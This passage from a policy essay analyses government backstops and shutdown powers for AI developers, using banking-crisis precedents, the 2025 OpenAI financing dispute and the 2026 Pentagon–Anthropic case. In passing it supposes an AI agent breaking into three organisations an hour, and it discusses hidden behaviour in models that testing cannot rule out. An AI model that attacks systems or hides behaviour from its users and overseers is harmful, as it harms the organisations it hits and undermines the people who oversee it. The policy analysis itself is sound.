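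The European evidence therefore counts more against lending to weak banks on generous terms than against Bagehot's rule, which requires sound borrowers and a high rate. Nor does it show that carelessness was the only cause. Drechsler and colleagues think governments encouraged some of the purchases because they needed buyers for their bonds.

### A developer's choice

The same reasoning applies to an AI developer deciding whether to pay for a safety precaution. Suppose an accident would cost 100 and has a 10% chance of happening, and a precaution costing 5 would cut that chance to 2%. If the developer bears the whole loss, the precaution reduces its expected loss from 10 to 2. The developer takes the precaution because it saves 8 and costs only 5.

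If others pay half the cost of an accident, the precaution saves the developer only 4, which is less than it costs, so the developer skips it. Charging the developer 25 for each rescue raises its loss per accident from 50 to 75. The precaution then saves 6 and is worth buying again.

Sharing the cost in this way, with or without the charge, changes who pays for the accident but not how much damage it does. Suppose instead that a response team halves the damage, so an accident costs only 50 in total. The precaution then saves only 4 in total, and skipping it is efficient even if the developer bears the whole remaining loss.

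| Situation | Damage from an accident | Developer's loss per accident | Value of the precaution to the developer | Takes it? | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backstop | 100 | 100 | 8 | Yes | 7 |
| Others pay half | 100 | 50 | 4 | No | 10 |
| Others pay half, with a charge of 25 | 100 | 75 | 6 | Yes | 7 |
| Backstop halves the damage | 50 | 50 | 4 | No | 5 |

The last column adds the expected damage to the price of any precaution. When others pay half, the developer saves money but the total cost rises from 7 to 10. When a response team halves the damage, the developer makes the same decision and the total falls to 5, so the team is worth having if it costs less than 2 to maintain. Critics who point out that companies take fewer precautions under a backstop therefore need to show that it only shifts costs to others, because a backstop that lowers the total cost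 can justify some of the lost caution.

In practice a backstop will usually do some of both, and the numbers for an AI accident are unknown. A charge also works only if the developer can pay it. A company with assets worth 40 can lose at most 40, so the precaution saves it only 3.2, and it skips the precaution however much it would legally owe. The worst AI accidents could cost far more than any company is worth, so governments and victims would bear most of the loss even without a backstop. A charge after such an accident comes too late. Officials would have to require the precaution, or charge fees in advance and lower them for developers that take it.

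### The dispute over OpenAI's financing

A possible backstop for AI companies became a public dispute after Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, spoke at a *Wall Street Journal* conference on 5 November 2025. She said the company hoped banks, private investors and perhaps the government would help finance its chips. She mentioned a federal "backstop" that would guarantee the loans, so that lenders would charge less and lend more against the same equipment. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word had muddied her point.

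The next day David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that the country had at least five leading developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that it should fail if it made mistakes it could not fix. OpenAI planned to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected to end 2025 with annualised revenue above $20 billion. It did want other kinds of public support, and in October had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres.

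A loan guarantee of the kind Friar described would mostly shift costs from the developer to taxpayers. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion for chips, and a federal guarantee lowers the interest rate from 9% to 5%, saving the developer $400 million a year. If it has a 5% chance of defaulting each year and the chips would then sell for half the value of the loan, taxpayers take on an expected loss of $250 million a year. The lenders would also have much less reason to check whether the chips will earn enough to repay them. The guarantee would not make the data centre safer or more useful, so the government would need some other reason to offer it.

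Judge argues that no government can credibly promise, as Sacks did, to rule out rescues, because a large failure hurts people who had no part in the company's decisions. If hospitals and banks relied on a failing developer's model, officials would face heavy pressure to save the company. She cites an old maxim that regulators should let the first bank fail and save all the others, which gives every bank a reason not to be the riskiest. She suggests that officials may have ignored this maxim in 2008 because they lacked clear authority to limit the damage from the first failure. Her Emergency Guarantee Authority is partly meant to give officials the confidence to let a firm fail.

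A resolution procedure for failed AI developers would help limit moral hazard, because lenders would have good reason to believe the government when it refused a bailout. The 1890 rescue of Barings is an imperfect precedent. It protected outsiders, but the partners still had to pay.

Altman also said, in an interview released that week, that the federal government becomes the insurer of last resort for anything sufficiently huge, whether or not it has agreed to be. He later said he meant disasters such as an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure, and that he did not want the government to write insurance policies for AI companies. But if the government will pay for such a disaster anyway, developers already have some of that insurance without paying for it.

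### Where carelessness could appear

No study appears to have measured moral hazard from an AI backstop yet. The banking evidence suggests where to look for it, but the three proposed capacities give people quite different reasons to change their behaviour.

Reserved compute is the backstop most likely to make users careless. A hospital that can borrow a replacement model has less reason to pay for a second supplier. Sharing a reserve can be efficient when failures are independent. Suppose ten hospitals would each need 10 chips in an emergency, and no more than three ever have one at the same time. They could share 30 chips instead of buying 100. But if all ten rely on the same model and it fails, they will all need help on the same day, and the reserve will cover only three. The reserve's managers should therefore require each hospital to keep some fallback of its own, such as staff who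 can do the most urgent work without AI for a day. They should also ask which model each hospital depends on, as the Bank of England kept track of the names on its bills.

Response teams create less moral hazard because they limit damage without compensating anyone for it. A householder with a fire brigade nearby still has reason to prevent fires, because the brigade does not pay for what burns. But a company might employ fewer security engineers if the government's specialists were free and always available. Charging large companies for the specialists' time would discourage that, though it could also make them slower to call for help.

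Officials can become careless too. An official who can shut a model down may be more willing to approve its release, expecting to correct any mistake later. That is reasonable for a model running in a few known data centres, but a serious error for one whose weights anyone can download, because an emergency order cannot recall the copies.

The threat of a shutdown order is unlikely to make developers careless, because this would switch off their main product. They are more likely to hide an incident to avoid the order.

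### Stigma and concealment

Banks have hidden their need for emergency help even when it was cheap, because using it signals weakness. This reluctance is called stigma. In December 2007 the Fed began auctioning loans to the same banks that could borrow at its discount window, against the same collateral. Many banks bid more at auction than the discount window charged, which they would not have done if they cared only about price.

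Armantier and colleagues (2015) used these bids to estimate that banks would pay a premium of about 0.44 percentage points to avoid the discount window, rising to 1.26 after Lehman failed. On a 28-day loan of $1 billion, that is about $340,000 extra at the lower figure and $980,000 at the higher one. Auction winners, unlike discount window borrowers, waited a few days for their money, so bidding did not suggest that a bank was desperate in the way that a visit to the window might. That difference is probably part of the reason for the stigma.

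An AI developer has stronger reasons than a bank to stay silent, because a bank that asks for help at least receives a loan, while a developer that reports a dangerous model may lose the use of it. Suppose reporting an incident would lead to a suspension that costs the company $100 million, and a hidden incident has a 30% chance of coming to light. Hiding it would cost an average of $30 million plus 30% of any penalty, so the penalty would have to exceed about $233 million to make reporting cheaper. At the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum of $20 million a day, penalties would take 12 days to reach that amount.

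Officials could also make reporting less costly. If a company that reported promptly faced only a narrow restriction costing it $20 million, reporting would be cheaper than hiding even if hiding carried no penalty. Real executives would also weigh their reputation, their legal advice and the harm to other people. But the example suggests that a mild first response can encourage honesty as much as a very large fine.

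Experts surveyed by RAND tended to take a similar view. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American specialists to judge 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds. The specialists rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the two most promising, and mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards as among the least. They were not very optimistic about any of the measures, and they answered in early 2025, before the incidents and bills of 2026. Their answers are informed opinions and do not show how companies would behave. Romanosky and colleagues suggest well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for dangers.

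The German banking evidence seems to point the other way, since measures against managers reduced moral hazard and warnings did not. But German supervisors could inspect a bank's accounts, while a government may learn of an AI incident only if the developer reports it. Treating developers harshly after they report would discourage future reports. Officials should therefore aim penalties at managers who ignored known dangers or concealed an incident, and be more lenient when an incident is reported promptly. They should also base any charge on the accident itself, because a company that pays only when it calls for help can save money by not calling.

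Making contact routine would reduce the stigma. In October 2008 the Treasury put $125 billion into nine large banks at once, partly so that accepting the money would not mark any one of them as weak. Similarly, all AI developers could speak to the response team every week, whether or not anything had happened. An engineer with a worrying log entry could then mention it on a scheduled call.

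## Who decides, when it ends and who answers for it

An engineer who mentions a worrying log entry on a weekly call has to trust the official who hears it, because that official may be able to shut down her company's main product. Central banks earn some of this kind of trust by being independent of elected governments. They lose part of that independence when they lend in an emergency, and American law now makes it very hard to give an AI agency the same independence.

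### Why governments give up control of money

A government that controls the money supply can print money to pay its bills or cut interest rates before an election, and the inflation comes later. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) traces the American remedy to the Revolutionary War, when Congress printed so much money that the currency became almost worthless. Congress then set up a bank whose directors answered only to private shareholders. Alexander Hamilton wanted its successor to resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies" in the same way. Today the Federal Reserve sets its own budget, and its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms. A president can remove them only "for cause".

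The case for this distance from elected officials is weaker for emergency lending. An interest rate affects everyone who borrows, while an emergency loan helps particular firms and may lose public money, so voters expect someone they elected to answer for it. The Fed has also needed the Treasury's help. Paulson's letter supported the Bear Stearns loan in 2008, Congress has required the Treasury Secretary's approval for emergency lending since 2010, and the Treasury put up money to absorb the first losses on emergency loans in 2020.

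A shutdown order is more like an emergency loan than an interest rate decision, because it singles out one company. Independence would still be useful. A president might want to shut down a model that embarrasses him, or keep a popular one running until after an election, and an independent body could more credibly refuse both. But anyone can judge the Fed against published figures for inflation and employment, and no such figure shows whether an AI body has ordered too many shutdowns or too few. An independent body would also be further from the intelligence agencies, police and armed forces whose help it might need within hours.

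### What independence the Supreme Court left

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided two cases about officials President Trump had tried to fire. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) concerned the Federal Trade Commission, whose five members served seven-year terms. A president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The justices voted six to three to strike down that protection and overrule a precedent from 1935. In the other case they let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor accused of mortgage fraud, stay in office while she fights her removal. Trump had not given her the evidence and a chance to reply, though a written reply would have been enough.

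According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Supreme Court treats enforcing a law against private parties as executive power, and a president must be able to fire the officials who exercise it. Ordering a company to switch off a model would almost certainly count as exercising that power. Congress could create an AI commission whose members serve long terms, but a president could probably fire any member who refused to sign an order.

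The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) points out that the Fed is the only exception so far. The exception is based on the history of the first national banks, and an AI regulator has no comparable predecessor. Congress could not safely give the job to the Fed either, because a footnote in the Cook ruling declines to endorse new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

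Congress can still require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members present, or more than a bare majority of votes. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can slow an agency down or stop it from acting. Federal judges keep their life tenure, so they are the most independent people left to check an order. American surveillance law already lets the Attorney General start watching a suspected foreign agent at once in an emergency, but requires an application to a special court of federal judges within seven days.

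### A secretary, a commission or several signatures

| | Cabinet secretary | Multi-member commission | Several signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely time to decide | Minutes to hours | Hours to days | Hours, if the signatories have practised |
| Distance from the president | None | Little since June 2026 | Some, if a judge must confirm the order |
| Who answers for a mistake | One named person | The members together | Each person who signed |
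| Main danger | One person's grudge or error | Deadlock or missing members | A signatory nobody can reach |

Both bills of July 2026 give the decision to a cabinet secretary, which is the fastest choice, but requiring several officials to agree can also be quick. In March 2023, the government took one weekend to approve protection for all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, although the law required agreement from two thirds of the Fed's board, two thirds of the deposit insurer's board and the Treasury Secretary, who first had to consult the President.

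Suppose an official has a 20% chance of signing an unjustified order and a 90% chance of signing a justified one.

| Rule | Unjustified orders that go ahead | Justified orders that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 20% | 90% |
| Any two of three must sign | 10% | 97% |
| All three must sign | 1% | 73% |

Requiring two of three officials to sign does better on both counts than relying on one. But these figures assume that the three decide independently. If one president can fire them all, an unjustified order that the president wants may pass almost as easily as with one signature. A sensible compromise would let any two of three named officials issue an order lasting up to 14 days, and require a judge's approval to extend it.

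### The Pentagon against Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government used a national security power against the AI company Anthropic, and two courts disagreed about whether it had acted lawfully. The fullest account is *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), an order by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. (The Pentagon now calls itself the Department of War.) The Pentagon had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and in late 2025 it demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

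On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree and said he would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation came on 3 March.

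The government's whole justification was a four-page memo that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote after Trump and Hegseth had made their announcements. Michael feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that it couldn't, because Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new version first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from doing other business with Anthropic. The remaining justification was distrust of the company, which Michael tied to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond.

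The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, which is rarely used, according to the administrative law blog Notice & Comment. That case went to a federal appeals court in Washington. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 25 September the same two upheld the designation. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that they thought the Pentagon had enough grounds to see a security risk in continuing to build Claude into its systems. The third judge dissented, and Anthropic said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review.

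The government has a serious argument that an army should not have to depend on a supplier that might quietly build its own moral limits into the next version of a product. Testing may not reveal such limits, since nobody can yet inspect a model's weights well enough to rule out hidden behaviour. Elected leaders, unlike Anthropic, also answer to voters for how the country fights.

These are good reasons to buy from another company, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so. They don't justify stopping a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military. The threat to use the Defense Production Act also fits badly with a fear of sabotage, because officials would be unlikely to force a company they suspected of sabotage to supply their systems. The appeals court reviewed a narrower set of restrictions than Lin did, which may explain part of the disagreement. But its ruling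 shows how far judges may defer to officials who cite national security.

### Trusting the same officials with an off switch

A shutdown power would give officials much more leverage than the supply-chain label. In the earlier example, a 45-day suspension cost about $2 billion, ten times the value of Anthropic's Pentagon contract. An official could win a contract dispute just by hinting at such an order, and no court would know about it. The statute should require officials to log every conversation in which they mention the power to a company, and bar anyone negotiating a contract with that company from taking part in the decision to use it.

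Courts may also rule too late. Lin first blocked the government's actions on 26 March, 27 days after the announcements, and her final ruling took six months. The appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and took nearly seven months to rule. A 45-day shutdown order would have expired long before either court's final ruling.

A department's review of its own decision is faster but less convincing. Miller (2026) reports in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the Pentagon reconsidered its decision in June and upheld it, and that Anthropic complained it should have been told sooner. Under both bills, a company would first appeal to the department that issued the order.

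The dispute could also discourage early warnings. Michael, who wrote the memo, is also building the SI Force's system for AI companies to report breaches. Anthropic's engineers might reasonably hesitate before calling him about a fault in their own model.

Refusing to create a shutdown power would not remove these dangers, because officials can already use other laws. They acted against Anthropic under procurement law in March and export law in June. Combs (2026), in *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?*, raised the question of motive in the second case too. A purpose-built power with firm rules would be safer than this improvisation, as long as Congress also stopped officials from using other laws for the same purpose.

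### How the emergency lending ended

A high price helps emergency lending end by itself. In January 2009 the Fed's programme for companies' short-term debts held about $350 billion. As markets recovered, companies borrowed more cheaply elsewhere, and little was left when the programme closed in February 2010. Nothing similar would end a shutdown order, because the officials who keep it in force don't bear the losses it causes.

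The Treasury and the Fed disagreed about when to end the emergency lending of 2020. On 19 November Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin wrote to Jerome Powell, the Fed's chairman, that he would let the programmes backed by CARES Act money, including those for company bonds, expire on 31 December. He asked the Fed to return the unused money, and agreed to extend four other programmes for 90 days. The Fed publicly objected the same day, saying it would prefer to keep them all while the economy was still weak. Powell then agreed to return the money. In December Congress took back $429 billion and barred the Treasury from using its currency fund to back close copies of most of the expired programmes.

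Mnuchin argued that the programmes had done their job and that Congress had intended them to end that year. Markets had recovered, and companies and cities had borrowed little. The Fed was concerned about closing the programmes because infections were rising and a promise to lend can calm investors even when nobody borrows. Critics added that Mnuchin was taking tools away from his successor, since his party had just lost the presidential election. Markets stayed calm after the programmes closed, but the first successful vaccine trials had been announced in the same month as Mnuchin's decision, so the calm does not prove that the lending was no longer needed.

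Mnuchin could end the programmes because extending them required the Treasury's consent as well as the Fed's. With a loan programme, this rule means one nervous or partisan official could withdraw help too early. It would be a useful protection if applied to shutdown orders, since an order that needed two signatures to start and to renew would lapse if either signatory refused to renew it. However, the order could then lapse while the model was still dangerous.

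### Who examined the rescues

In October 2008 Congress created two bodies to watch the Treasury's rescue fund while officials were still spending it. One was a special inspector general, who could demand documents and pursue fraud. In November 2009 he reported that the New York Fed had failed to negotiate discounts with AIG's trading partners and had arranged for them to receive effectively full value on about $62 billion of contracts. The other was a five-member congressional panel, which could not compel evidence but hired its own valuation experts. In February 2009 it estimated that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for investments worth about $176 billion. Neither could reverse a decision, but both gave Congress figures that the Treasury had not volunteered.

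The equivalent oversight bodies of 2020 were weaker. When Trump signed the CARES Act, he declared that its new inspector general could not report to Congress without presidential supervision, and congressional leaders never agreed on a chair for the oversight commission. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general from other agencies.

An AI review board would therefore be safer in the legislative branch, alongside the GAO. The GAO's head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. The Slaughter ruling covers officials who use executive power, and a board that only investigates and reports should fall outside it. The board should examine refusals to act as well as orders, since an official can also misuse the power by sparing a friendly company.

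The Fed kept the names of its borrowers secret during the 2008 crisis because publicity might have started new runs. Bloomberg journalists sued for the records. Congress then made the Fed publish details of more than 21,000 emergency transactions in December 2010, and the Fed released its discount window records the following March, after losing in court. The Fed must now name borrowers within a year of closing an emergency programme, and about two years after a discount window loan. When an AI model is suspended, its name should be public immediately so that users can find a substitute, but the technical details can wait until engineers have fixed the flaw.

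### What the safeguards cost in speed

In the earlier example, an AI agent broke into three organisations an hour, so each hour spent on procedure before a shutdown would add about three victims. The delays below are assumptions.

| Safeguard | Delay before the order | Extra victims | Cost later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-page written finding, with a condition for ending the order | 1 hour | 3 | A full finding within three days |
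| Second signature | 1 hour | 3 | The same again at each renewal |
| Notice to the company and a short reply | 2 hours | 6 | Little |
| Automatic expiry | None | 0 | The order may lapse too soon |
| Outside review afterwards | None | 0 | Staff time, and some caution among officials |
| Compensation for a mistaken order | None | 0 | Public money |

Waiting for the company's reply takes longest, so officials will be most tempted to skip that step. Lin's ruling offers a reasonable test. A real emergency, such as the risk that a suspected terrorist group will move its money, can justify acting first. Otherwise the government must give notice, share its unclassified evidence and accept a written answer. Anthropic could easily have used such an answer to correct Michael's mistake about access to its models. During an attack, officials could issue the order and hear from the company the next day.

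Outsiders should be able to test whether the ending condition has been met. In June 2026 officials could have written that Fable 5 would return once independent testers found that a new filter stopped the reported technique in 99% of attempts. Officials will write the first version of a condition before they understand the problem, so it may be wrong. They should be able to change it, but only in writing and with reasons.

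Compensation is the hardest safeguard to design. Under existing law, a developer might get nothing. In 1952 the Supreme Court refused to order payment for oil terminals in Manila that the US Army had destroyed to keep them from the Japanese. Bird flu rules suggest a better approach. The US Agriculture Department pays farmers for birds it orders killed but not for birds that have already died of the disease, so a farmer who reports early loses less. Large farms must also have a plan for keeping infection out.

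An AI statute could similarly provide compensation for a developer's direct costs, such as refunds to customers, if the review board found that the danger was not real. A developer that had hidden the incident or ignored basic precautions would get nothing. If a three-day order cost $135 million and one order in three proved mistaken, full compensation would average $45 million per order. Charging the department that issued the order would make officials careful but might also make them hesitate in a real emergency. Paying from a central fund would avoid that hesitation, and the review board could still publish the name of an official who had ordered a shutdown without good evidence.
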